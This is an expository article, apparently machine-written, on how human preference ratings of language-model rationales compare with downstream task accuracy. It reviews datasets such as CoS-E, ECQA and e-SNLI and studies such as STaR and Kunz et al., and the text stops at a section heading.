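# Human Preference Ratings and Task Performance for Model-Generated Rationales

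## What a rationale is, and the two ways of scoring it

In research on language models, a rationale is an explanation in ordinary prose that a person or a model gives for an answer to a question. Researchers score rationales by ratings or by task performance. Ratings are human judgements of any kind about a rationale's quality. Task performance is how often a model answers correctly when it reads the rationales, writes them before answering, or trains on them. A single sentence in a rationale can affect the two scores differently.

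Take a multiple-choice question about everyday knowledge. A basketball has a hole in it but keeps its general shape; what would not be true of it? The choices are "punctured", "popular in America", "full of air", "gone" and "round", and the right one is "full of air". Here are two rationales for that answer:

- If a basketball had a hole in it but kept its shape, it would not be full of air.
- object with hole in, air cannot stay

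The first reads well but gives no reason, because it only restates the question as a statement with the answer inserted. The second is barely grammatical, but it contains the fact that determines the answer. It is a roughened version of an explanation that an annotator wrote for this question. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) uses the original as its example of a rationale that supplies background knowledge without giving the answer away.

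Label leakage means stating or implying the answer without giving a reason for it ("label" is the usual word for the answer that a dataset records as correct). The fluent basketball rationale only leaks the label, but many rationales also include something relevant. For a question about where in Spanish-speaking North America to find a great cup of coffee, one annotator wrote that Mexico is among the largest coffee producers. Anyone who sees the choices can pick "mexico" from that sentence without reading the question, but the sentence also contains a relevant fact.

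### Three ways a model can use a rationale

The model that uses the rationale is the downstream model. It may or may not be the model that wrote it.

In a pipeline, one model generates a rationale and a second model uses it to choose an answer. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example. A GPT model was given the question and its answer choices, followed by the words "commonsense says", and trained to continue with an explanation. BERT then took the question, the explanation and one answer choice at a time, and scored each choice.

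Pipelines differ in what the reading model sees. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, studied a version that hides the question. In their example, the model must choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" given only the remark that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time. Hiding the question forces the answer to depend on the rationale, but it also makes the task stranger. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, show the reading model both the question and the rationale, so it can ignore the rationale. In either version, an experimenter can swap one rationale for another between the two models and keep everything else fixed, which makes pipelines convenient for comparing rationales.

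A single model can also write a rationale and then answer. The text before the answer is a reasoning trace, which is one kind of rationale. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) trained a model to work in this order. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the same order without further training, by putting worked examples in the prompt for a large model to imitate. The order matters because these models generate text from left to right. WT5 (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020, *WT5?!*) gives its answer before its explanation, so the explanation cannot change the answer.

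The remaining use is training, through which an explanation of that kind can still affect answers. The rationale may be an extra target, where the model learns to produce the explanation as well as the answer, in the hope that learning to explain improves its answers. It may also be an extra input. In one experiment, Rajani and colleagues gave BERT human explanations during training and then tested it on questions without them. Sun and colleagues varied the share of training questions that came with a rationale from 5 to 100 percent.

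### The datasets that recur

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets of questions and three sets of explanations written for them. The gold label is the answer that a dataset records as correct. A gold rationale is a human-written rationale that comes with a dataset, and it is not necessarily of high quality.

CommonsenseQA, the source of the basketball question, contains 12,247 questions with five choices each. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, showed crowdworkers a concept such as "river" with three related ones ("waterfall", "bridge", "valley") and asked them to write questions that only one of the three would answer. The workers then added two more wrong choices to each question.

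Rajani and colleagues collected the Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E) dataset for these questions. One annotator per question saw the correct answer, highlighted the relevant words and wrote a short justification. Automatic checks rejected little other than very short entries, copied text and stock phrases. An early version covers questions with three choices, and version 1.11 covers questions with all five choices.

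The explanations in CoS-E are poor, so results that use the dataset should be read with caution. Narang and colleagues quote one entry in which the answer is "cooties" and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". They also showed raters 100 of the dataset's explanations, and a majority of raters agreed that the explanation supported the answer in only 16 percent of cases. Sun and colleagues reviewed all 1,221 explanations in the development set of version 1.11 and judged that 88 percent add no background knowledge and that nearly 45 percent leak the answer and add nothing else.

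ECQA (Explanations for CommonsenseQA) is a later, more careful set of explanations for the same questions. Each explanation argues for the right choice and against the wrong ones. Sun and colleagues noticed that the explanations always start with the right choice, so a model can learn to find the answer from the order of the sentences. Shuffling the sentences removes that clue.

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, has 570,152 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence in each pair entails the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how workers wrote the second sentence to fit a photo caption, and four more people then labeled about a tenth of the pairs. For that tenth, the gold label is the one that at least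 three of the five labels agree on, and about 2 percent of the pairs have no such majority.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to SNLI. In one example, the caption describes a woman standing behind a laughing child on a swing, and the second sentence describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The explanation for the label "neutral" is that a child is not necessarily a daughter and a woman is not necessarily a mother. The explanations are cleaner than those in CoS-E, with an error rate just under 10 percent in a sample of 1,000. They are also formulaic, and a model given only the explanation can predict the correct label 97 percent of the time.

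### How people rate rationales

Ratings come in three formats. In a head-to-head choice, the rater sees two rationales for the same answer and picks one or declares a tie. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) used three raters per pair in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*. They always showed the gold label, because raters in pilot studies found it hard to be fair to an explanation of an answer they thought wrong. Raters can prefer one rationale even when both are bad, so Sun and colleagues let them answer "neither".

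A rater using a scale grades one rationale at a time, often on several attributes. The same 2021 study used seven, including grammar, factual accuracy, support for the label and whether the explanation introduces new information. Five of the seven had only two options, which makes them close to the remaining format, the yes/no verdict. In that format, Narang and colleagues asked five raters whether the explanation supports the label and took the majority answer. Kunz and colleagues asked five questions: whether the rationale is well formed, supports the label, is factually correct, offers a valid line of reasoning and adds anything new.

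Which rationale raters prefer can depend on the question they are asked. Both basketball rationales arguably support the label, but the clumsy one adds new information and the fluent one, though well formed, does not. When asked for a single overall verdict, raters weigh these qualities differently.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree once chance agreement is taken out:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

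Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between raters, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to the rationales at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters agree less than expected by chance. Suppose pairs of raters differ on 20 percent of items and half of all verdicts are "yes". Random verdicts would differ about 50 percent of the time, so alpha is 0.6. If 95 percent of verdicts are "yes", random verdicts would differ only 9.5 percent of the time, so raters who differ on just 8 percent of items get an alpha of about 0.16. A low alpha can therefore mean that raters judge the items differently or that the items hardly vary.

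Raters agree only modestly about rationales. The head-to-head comparisons in the 2021 study had alphas between 0.2 and 0.5, and Kunz and colleagues report values from −0.06 to 0.73, depending on the question and on whose rationales the raters were judging. When careful raters disagree about which rationale is better, their average verdict is a noisy measurement, which limits how strongly it can correlate with task performance or anything else.

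### The benefit of a rationale

For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, the benefit of a rationale $r$ to the downstream model is

$$\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, first with the rationale and then without it. If the clumsy basketball rationale raises the probability of "full of air" from 0.4 to 0.8, its benefit is log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. A rationale that leaves the probability alone has a benefit of zero, and one that misleads the model has a negative benefit. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, average a difference of this form over a test set.

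The accuracy counterpart, which is simpler, is the share of questions the model gets right with rationales minus the share of the same questions it gets right without them. The second share is the no-rationale baseline. For small models that researchers train themselves, getting this baseline usually means training a second copy on the questions alone, because a model trained with a rationale for every question is at a disadvantage without one.

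Accuracy changes only when the model's top choice changes, so it misses other gains in confidence. The logarithmic version captures those gains, but it also penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. The two can even differ in sign. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.4 and a wrong answer 0.5 on each of ten questions. If rationales raise the right answer's probability to 0.6 on nine questions and lower it to 0.001 on the tenth, accuracy rises from zero to 90 percent, but the average logarithmic benefit is about −0.23.

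The formula applies as it stands to a rationale that the model reads, or writes before answering. When rationales are used for training, they are no longer present when the model answers, so the comparison is between a model trained with a whole set of rationales and one trained without them. This measures the benefit of the set, not of any single rationale.

The fluent rationale in the opening example contains the answer, so a model that reads it will probably choose "full of air", and the formula will give a high score to an empty restatement. REV and RORA are designed to count only the information that a rationale adds beyond such a restatement. The high score also depends on the writer knowing the answer, as the CoS-E annotators did. A model that writes rationales for new questions can only restate its own guess. If it guesses "round", the downstream model receives a fluent rationale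 for the wrong answer.

### Three forms of mismatch

"Human ratings and task performance disagree" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one does not establish the others.

Ratings may be unrelated to benefit, meaning that across many rationales, how much people liked one doesn't predict how much it helped the model. This can be true whether every rationale helps or none does. To detect it, a researcher needs both scores for many rationales, or at least for several sources of them.

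The rationale people prefer may make a model less accurate than it would be with no rationale. For example, a polished argument for "round" could lead the model to reject a correct answer it would otherwise have given. An experiment needs a no-rationale baseline to show this, because without one it can show only that the preferred rationale led to lower accuracy than the other rationale.

A rationale that raters dislike may still raise the model's accuracy. Raters might reject "object with hole in, air cannot stay" for its grammar, even though it supplies a fact the model lacked. Showing that the rationale helped also requires comparing accuracy with the baseline and checking for leakage, because a garbled rationale that happens to contain the right answer will raise accuracy by giving that answer away.

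### Plausibility, faithfulness, human utility and benefit to the model

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale seems to a reader, and most ratings measure something close to it. The fluent basketball rationale is plausible enough to a rater in a hurry because it is true, grammatical and on topic. A rater who checks whether it gives a reason will find it less convincing.

Faithfulness is how well a rationale reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Suppose the model chose "full of air" only because "hole" and "air" often occur together in its training text. The clumsy rationale would still be true and useful, but it would be wrong about why the model chose that answer. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that WT5 could produce a reasonable-sounding explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its prediction. Faithfulness and agreement with humans are easiest to tell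 apart for extractive rationales, which are words picked out of the question instead of free text. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) measure agreement with humans by comparing the words a model picks with the words people highlighted. They then measure faithfulness by masking the model's words and checking whether its prediction changes. There is no equally simple test for free text, because the reasons it gives need not appear in the question.

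Human utility is how much a rationale improves a person's own answers or judgements. The test is similar to the one for models. People do a task with and without the rationale, and the score is the difference in their performance. In simulatability, a long-standing version of the test, people predict the model's answer. An adult who knows that punctured balls go flat gains nothing from either basketball rationale when answering the question, but a child might learn something from the clumsy one.

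How much a rationale helps a model also depends on what the model already stores. A reminder about holes and air doesn't help a large model that stores that fact, but it may help a small one that doesn't. The same sentence can therefore be plausible to a rater, unfaithful to the model that wrote it, useless to an adult and useful to a small downstream model.

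## Preference studies: which rationales raters choose, and why

Wiegreffe and colleagues (preprint 2021, published 2022) asked crowdworkers to choose between explanations written by GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model from OpenAI, and explanations that other crowdworkers had written for the CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI datasets. This version of GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions and is far weaker than current models, so its scores are outdated. The way raters chose is still informative, and later researchers reused much of the design.

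### GPT-3 against crowdworkers

GPT-3 was given the correct answer to each question and only had to explain it. Its prompt held 8 to 24 worked examples, each with a question, the correct answer and an explanation, followed by a new question and its correct answer. The researchers generated explanations this way for 250 CommonsenseQA questions and 250 SNLI pairs, and three raters compared each one with the dataset's own explanation. The researchers ran the comparison twice, first using worked examples from the dataset, then using examples with explanations they had written more carefully themselves.

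| Dataset | Who wrote the prompt's explanations | Raters chose GPT-3 (%) | Raters chose the dataset (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowdworkers | 44.8 | 20.3 | 34.9 |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 78.9 | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| ECQA | Crowdworkers | 34.4 | 52.7 | 12.9 |
| ECQA | Researchers | 45.7 | 44.5 | 9.7 |
| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers | 24.8 | 63.6 | 11.6 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 40.7 | 49.6 | 9.7 |

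When GPT-3 was given the better examples, raters preferred its explanations to CoS-E's by a wide margin, were split roughly evenly between its explanations and ECQA's, and slightly preferred e-SNLI's. The CoS-E result is weak evidence of quality because so many of that dataset's explanations are broken. For example, the answer to a question about the result of applying for a job is "being employed", and the CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job". GPT-3 wrote, "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome."

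All three raters reasonably preferred GPT-3's sentence to the CoS-E entry. Two also preferred it to the ECQA entry, which provides a step between the question and the answer by mentioning that applicants go to an interview before they get the job. Like the basketball rationale, GPT-3's sentence is fluent but lacks such a step, and it adds only that employment is good.

The attribute ratings fit this example. Raters graded each explanation on its own, and the researchers put the average grades on a scale from −1 to 1. On CommonsenseQA, ECQA scored higher than GPT-3 on new information (0.6 to 0.1) but lower on grammar (0.1 to 1.0) and overall acceptability (0.1 to 0.5). The lower acceptability may be partly because raters never saw the wrong answer choices. Much of ECQA's text explains why those choices are wrong, which may have looked like clutter to the raters. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge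 that this could have biased raters against ECQA. On SNLI, e-SNLI scored much higher than GPT-3 on acceptability (0.7 to 0.0), with only slightly more new information (0.2 to 0.1).

The researchers also computed Spearman correlations between acceptability and the other attributes. These measure how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grammar had the highest correlation at 0.31, followed by support for the label (0.22), factual accuracy (0.17) and new information (0.05). These correlations alone don't show that raters reward good grammar or are indifferent to learning something new.

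That conclusion is stronger than the pooled correlations support, because they combine explanations from five sources. CoS-E is ungrammatical and scored −0.9 on acceptability, which raises the correlation for grammar. ECQA is informative but scored poorly, which lowers the correlation for new information. The correlations therefore partly reflect differences between the sources.

Another experiment in the same study avoids this problem by comparing GPT-3's explanations only with each other. The researchers drew five explanations per question from GPT-3, had raters accept or reject them, and trained a smaller model to predict which ones raters would accept. For 156 of the 250 CommonsenseQA questions, this filter chose an explanation other than GPT-3's default. Raters found these choices more acceptable than the defaults (0.6 against 0.3) and far more informative (0.7 against 0.1), though slightly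 less grammatical (0.8 against 1.0). Against ECQA, GPT-3's share of the votes rose from 45.7 to 70.1 percent. So when all the candidates are readable, raters' approval does seem to be related to content.

But a version of the filter given only the explanation, without the question or the answer, also did fairly well. Its pick satisfied all three raters 47 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a random pick and 60 percent for the full filter. The explanation's text alone therefore accounted for more than half of the full filter's improvement over chance. Cues in the text include grammar and factual accuracy, since a false statement is often recognizable by itself.

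In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) repeated the ECQA comparison with GPT-3.5. They gave the model relevant facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and prompted it to argue against the wrong choices as well as for the right one. This time the raters could see all the choices. They preferred the model's rationale 67.2 percent of the time, although agreement between them was very low (an alpha of 0.13). The newer model, the added facts and the arguments against wrong choices were all introduced together, so their effects can't be separated.

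Preference for the model's rationales correlated at 0.27 to 0.29 with factual accuracy, sufficiency, support for the answer, ease of understanding and how convincingly the rationale rejected the other choices. The correlation with new information was 0.21, compared with 0.05 in the earlier study. Conciseness correlated only weakly with preference (0.08), and raters preferred the model's rationales even though they found them more repetitive.

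### STaR: preference and accuracy rise together

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured both preference and accuracy in *STaR*. STaR, or "Self-Taught Reasoner", trains a model on its own rationales. The researchers gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a handful of worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every training question. They kept the rationales that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. In the full version, the model also retried the questions it missed, with the correct answer as a hint. They added the new rationales that reached the correct answer to the training data, without the hint.

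On CommonsenseQA, the full version reached 72.5 percent accuracy. GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without a rationale reached 60.0 percent, and GPT-J with only the worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting) reached 36.6 percent.

The human evaluation used 50 questions that both the few-shot model and a STaR model had answered correctly. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked three rationales for each of 10 questions: one from the few-shot model, one from STaR and a human-written one from CoS-E. They were 30 percent more likely to rank STaR's rationale above the few-shot one (p = .039), and 74 percent more likely to prefer it to the human-written one (p < .001). Read as ratios, these are splits of about 57 to 43 and 64 to 36. The test used the version of STaR without hints, which had an accuracy of 68.8 percent.

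The training that raised accuracy also produced rationales that people liked somewhat better, which is evidence against a general rule that accuracy and preference ratings diverge. Raters' preference for STaR's rationales over human ones is much less meaningful. For a question about the opposite of remembering, the human rationale was "Health complications", while STaR's explained that someone who forgets something is likely not to remember it. Zelikman and colleagues caution that "we do not believe that this indicates human-level rationale-generation performance" and attribute the result to the difficulty of getting good rationales from people.

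The two improvements are also only loosely linked. Both models had answered all 50 questions correctly, whereas the accuracy gain comes from questions that the few-shot model got wrong. The experiment shows that a better system wrote slightly more popular rationales, but it doesn't show that the popular rationales were the ones that improved accuracy.

The appendix even contains a hint of the opposite. Some of STaR's rationales on CommonsenseQA consist only of a claim that the answer must have a certain property and a claim that one choice has it. In one example, the claims are that the answer must be something people get from learning about science, and that learning about science increases knowledge. Zelikman and colleagues call such rationales "perhaps useful to the model" but "opaque and unexplanatory" to a human reader. They didn't test whether these rationales helped.

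### Twelve attributes behind the votes

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) used votes that other researchers had collected. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The rest came from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations with human votes. Li and colleagues kept 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 general and mathematical reasoning questions from MT-Bench.

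Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo 32B) scored the responses on 12 attributes, and the three lead authors scored a random sample. The researchers then trained a set of decision trees to predict each vote from the attribute scores. They used SHAP values to find out which attributes mattered. A SHAP value is the average change in a prediction from adding one attribute's score, across all possible orders of adding the scores.

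Pairing each of two datasets with each of four sources of scores gives eight lists of the five most influential attributes. Correctness appears in all eight lists, completeness in seven, plausibility in five and grammar in none. The consistent presence of correctness suggests that voters did not reward style alone.

How much this result weakens the case against raters depends on what they were comparing. In the GPT-3 study, both explanations defended the same correct answer. In Chatbot Arena, each response contains its own answer, and one of the two may be wrong. Li and colleagues' definition of correctness covers answers as well as steps. Voters may therefore have been good at spotting wrong answers, so the result doesn't establish whether they can pick the sounder of two rationales for the same answer.

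The attribute scores have problems too. Li and colleagues define plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth", but a judge that finds an argument convincing will tend to mark it correct as well. A judge that favours long responses could also easily score them as more complete. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for models that act as judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than human annotators did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less than people did. On MT-Bench, informativeness makes a vote more likely according to Gemini's scores but less likely according to GPT-4o's and OLMo's, which isn't very surprising with 80 questions.

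Human attribute scores are an imperfect alternative because a rater's bad overall impression can affect them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) mixed in decoys, which were responses to a different prompt from the one shown. Crowdworkers correctly marked the decoys as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though showing a text under the wrong prompt doesn't make it less true or coherent. Wiegreffe and colleagues limited this effect by asking about grammar and truth before showing the question, and by collecting acceptability judgments in a separate run.

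### Ease of reading

Fluency affected ratings in the 2021 comparisons partly because it varied so much. Some of the human explanations were written in very poor English. Fewer than 1 percent of the newer outputs that Hosking and colleagues studied had fluency errors, too few to affect the ratings.

A large set of French votes makes it possible to look for subtler effects. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They modeled the probability that response A beats response B as

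$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \, \Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each $\beta$ is the general popularity of the model that wrote the response. $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two responses, in standard deviations, on a feature $f$ such as length, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Because every model has its own $\beta$, a feature doesn't get a large $\gamma_f$ just because it is common in a popular model's responses.

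Standard readability scores and average sentence length had almost no association with votes. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11.0 percent higher odds of winning. The same increase in vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50, was associated with 16.8 percent higher odds. Both associations are small. For two responses that would otherwise split the vote evenly, they correspond to winning about 52.6 and 53.9 percent of the time.

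Raters don't prefer simple language, either. When Hosking and colleagues told models to write as an expert would, with long words and technical terms, quality ratings rose slightly. Across all the models' outputs, perceived complexity correlated with quality at 0.53. Ease of reading is therefore a reasonable explanation for why raters reject garbled text, but not for how they choose between two well-written texts.

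### Length

How strongly people favour longer text varies between datasets. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses are barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940. In the French votes, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 8.3 percent higher odds of winning after adjustment for formatting, vocabulary and readability. The association was considerably stronger when the researchers adjusted for formatting alone. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer response most often when judging relevance in Hindi, where they did so 85.6 percent of the time.

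Longer responses often contain more, so these findings don't establish that people want length for its own sake. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of content. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal documents at three levels of quality, and 51 practicing lawyers chose between pairs. The lawyers picked the document from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. Because the better documents also tended to be longer, the researchers regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which was longer. Returning lawyers made 300 comparisons with these revised pairs.

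About 66 percent of the better documents' advantage over chance was associated with length. If the same share held for all the comparisons, the better documents would have won only about 56 percent of the time on quality apart from length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues decline to call the effect a bias, because good legal work needs space to cover exceptions and details.

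The same ambiguity affects rationales. A rationale that supplies a missing fact is usually longer than one that restates the question, so a rater who prefers longer rationales could choose the more useful one, but could equally choose one that is padded. The raters who preferred GPT-3.5's rationales while calling them repetitive at least tolerated some padding.

### Assertive tone

The clearest experimental evidence that style distorts judgement comes from a study of tone by Hosking and colleagues. They gave several models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. The models summarized news, described products and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive each text was. The researchers also carefully checked 300 outputs themselves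 for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be false.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. The researchers point out that this doesn't establish which causes which, because people may hear a good response as a confident one. The error counts are more convincing because the researchers changed the tone themselves and had a separate estimate of the truth. One limitation is that the researchers also served as the experts and knew the hypothesis.

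The result should carry over to rationales, although no one in this experiment rated them. A rationale is an argument for an answer, usually in confident language. "Air cannot stay" and "perhaps some air would escape" contain much the same fact about the basketball, but raters would probably score the second lower.

### The cost of checking

Raters can see a response's tone and length at a glance, but checking its facts takes work. Crowdworkers in the Hosking study agreed much more closely on whether a response refused the request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it contained factual errors (0.64). Refusals also lowered the overall quality score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did.

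Raters rarely have long to check what they are rating. In the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, the typical head-to-head comparison took about 30 seconds. Arena voters are volunteers. *compar:IA* (2026), the French platform's description of its own data, warns that some voters may not read both responses carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting instead.

Experts should find checking easier, and a large medical dataset suggests they do. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected votes from more than 700 clinicians, who also scored the responses for accuracy and harmlessness. Clinicians chose the response they had rated less accurate in only 2.1 percent of the 5,168 comparisons with full scores. In about another 37 percent, they had rated the two responses equally accurate, so something other than rated accuracy must have decided the vote.

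Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 versus 0.551, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect fit). Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. But completeness is hardly a surface feature of medical advice. The votes fit a milder interpretation, that clinicians seldom vote against accuracy when they see a difference in it, and use other qualities to break ties. Even this may give the clinicians too much credit, because each one gave both the vote and the scores, and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

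The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two documents and 4.73 minutes to score one against a detailed list of criteria. The quicker comparisons matched the intended order of quality more often, 66.9 percent of the time versus 54.2 percent for the scores. But much of that success was associated with length, and Yang and colleagues note that some of the saved time may reflect shortcuts such as choosing the longer document.

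### Explaining an answer the rater already knows

Wiegreffe and colleagues showed raters the gold label and told them to treat it as correct even if they disagreed. Raters of rationales from STaR and GPT-3.5 had similar instructions. This makes the comparison fair to both rationales, but it also means that raters don't need help finding the answer and instead have to decide whether the rationale justifies it.

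The sentence about applying for a job is acceptable for that purpose. It is true and agrees with the answer, and the rater has no reason to object that it gives the answer away. The fact about interviews helps this rater little, because the conclusion it leads to is already on the screen.

GPT-3 answered 50.8 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly. The researchers compared its explanations of the gold label for these questions with those for the questions it had missed, where it was explaining an answer it had not chosen. Mean acceptability was 0.5 for both groups, even though raters' scores for whether the new information supported the answer were lower for the missed questions (0.3, compared with 0.7).

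This evidence is indirect because none of these studies showed the same rationale to some raters with the answer and to others without it.

### What a vote leaves out

Wiegreffe, Mishra, Li and their colleagues never gave the rationales to a downstream model, so their results don't show whether the rationales improve task performance. For example, the near tie in votes between GPT-3 and ECQA is compatible with two outcomes. ECQA's explanations had much more new information, so a model that lacked those facts might have answered far better with them. Or it might have done equally well with either set, because both give the answer away.

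Researchers also cannot recover performance from votes by adjusting for style. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French rankings for formatting, length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured capability better than the raw one. Finding out whether the rationales people choose also help a model requires a separate experiment that gives the same rationales to both.

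## Studies that rate rationales and also give them to a model

Kunz and colleagues trained two language models to write explanations. They personally rated the explanations and measured how well a separate classifier answered questions when given each model's explanations. On commonsense questions, they rated one model's explanations much higher, but the classifier did about equally well with both.

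### Two writers and one reader

Both models that wrote the explanations were versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The single-task model learned only to write explanations, while the multi-task model also learned to predict the label.

For ECQA, a writer saw a question and one of its five answer choices, and explained why that choice was right ("justify") or wrong ("refute") without being told which it was. For e-SNLI, the writer saw the two sentences and explained how they were related, again without seeing the label.

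The reader was BERT. It saw everything the writer had seen, plus the explanation, and predicted the label. On ECQA, the choice with the highest "justify" score counted as its answer. The six versions of BERT differed in the explanations they saw:

| Explanations in training | Explanations in testing | ECQA accuracy (%) | ECQA macro-F1 | e-SNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8 | 0.378 | 89.8 |
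| Human | Human | 94.5 | 0.906 | 99.3 |
| Human | Single-task | 25.3 | 0.514 | 84.4 |
| Human and single-task | Single-task | 46.0 | 0.631 | 86.6 |
| Human | Multi-task | 23.1 | 0.489 | 84.3 |
| Human and multi-task | Multi-task | 46.8 | 0.634 | 86.3 |

Three of the researchers rated explanations for 200 random examples from each dataset. They judged grammar and truth from the explanation alone, then looked at the label to judge support, and finally used the full question to judge whether the reasoning was valid and whether anything was new. The paper doesn't mention hiding which model wrote which explanation. These are the shares of "yes" verdicts on ECQA:

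| Writer | Well formed (%) | Supports the label (%) | Factually correct (%) | Valid reasoning (%) | New information (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 | 49.0 | 17.3 |
| Single-task | 57.3 | 51.3 | 44.3 | 28.5 | 12.6 |
| Multi-task | 60.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 10.7 | 21.1 |

The raters accepted the single-task model's reasoning nearly three times as often as the multi-task model's. They also agreed with each other more about the models' explanations than about the human ones (alphas of 0.48 and 0.43 for validity, against 0.18), so noisy ratings are unlikely to explain the gap. Yet once BERT had trained on each model's explanations, its accuracy was 46.0 percent with the single-task ones and 46.8 percent with the multi-task ones. Kunz and colleagues give one figure per condition and no margin of error, so the two accuracies are best treated as equal.

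Both sets also beat the no-rationale baseline of 33.8 percent. The multi-task explanations added 13 points, even though the raters found valid reasoning in only about one in nine of them. However, the baseline is weak, because T5-base, another small model, gets 57.0 percent on CommonsenseQA questions without any rationale in experiments by Sun and colleagues. A better classifier might have gained nothing from the explanations.

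### Why accuracy fell while F1 rose

BERT needed training on generated explanations to use them well. When it had trained only on human explanations, generated ones lowered its accuracy to 25.3 and 23.1 percent, not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing. Human explanations on ECQA are a very reliable guide to whether a choice is right, so BERT had learned to rely on them. It then relied in the same way on explanations from models that were often wrong. Kunz and colleagues conclude that training on generated explanations teaches the classifier to distinguish reliable from unreliable information.

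Macro-F1 tells a different story, because it rose from 0.378 without explanations to 0.514 and 0.489 in these same two conditions. For the label "justify", F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of right choices that the classifier labels "justify", $FP$ is the number of wrong choices it labels "justify", and $FN$ is the number of right choices it labels "refute". Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for "refute". It depends on the label that each choice receives. Accuracy ignores those labels and depends only on which of a question's five choices has the highest "justify" score.

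Kunz and colleagues don't explain why the two measures disagree, but a hypothetical example shows how they can. Suppose two classifiers label the answer choices for 100 questions, with 100 right choices and 400 wrong ones. The first labels 90 of the right choices and 300 of the wrong ones "justify". Its F1 is 0.37 for "justify" and 0.39 for "refute", so its macro-F1 is 0.38. The second labels only 30 of the right choices and 100 of the wrong ones "justify". Its F1 scores are 0.26 and 0.78, so its macro-F1 is 0.52. The first classifier is better at separating right choices from wrong ones, since it labels 90 percent of the right choices and 75 percent of the wrong ones "justify", compared with 30 and 25 percent for the second. But its macro-F1 is lower because it uses the "justify" label far too often.

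Something like this probably happened to the BERT without explanations. It trained on equal numbers of right and wrong choices, whereas four of the five choices for each question are wrong. Its macro-F1 is below the 0.45 expected from a coin toss on this test, although its accuracy is well above chance. The rise in macro-F1 is therefore poor evidence that unfamiliar explanations helped. Accuracy is the more reliable measure here of whether a rationale helps a model answer correctly.

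### Well-rated explanations that lowered accuracy

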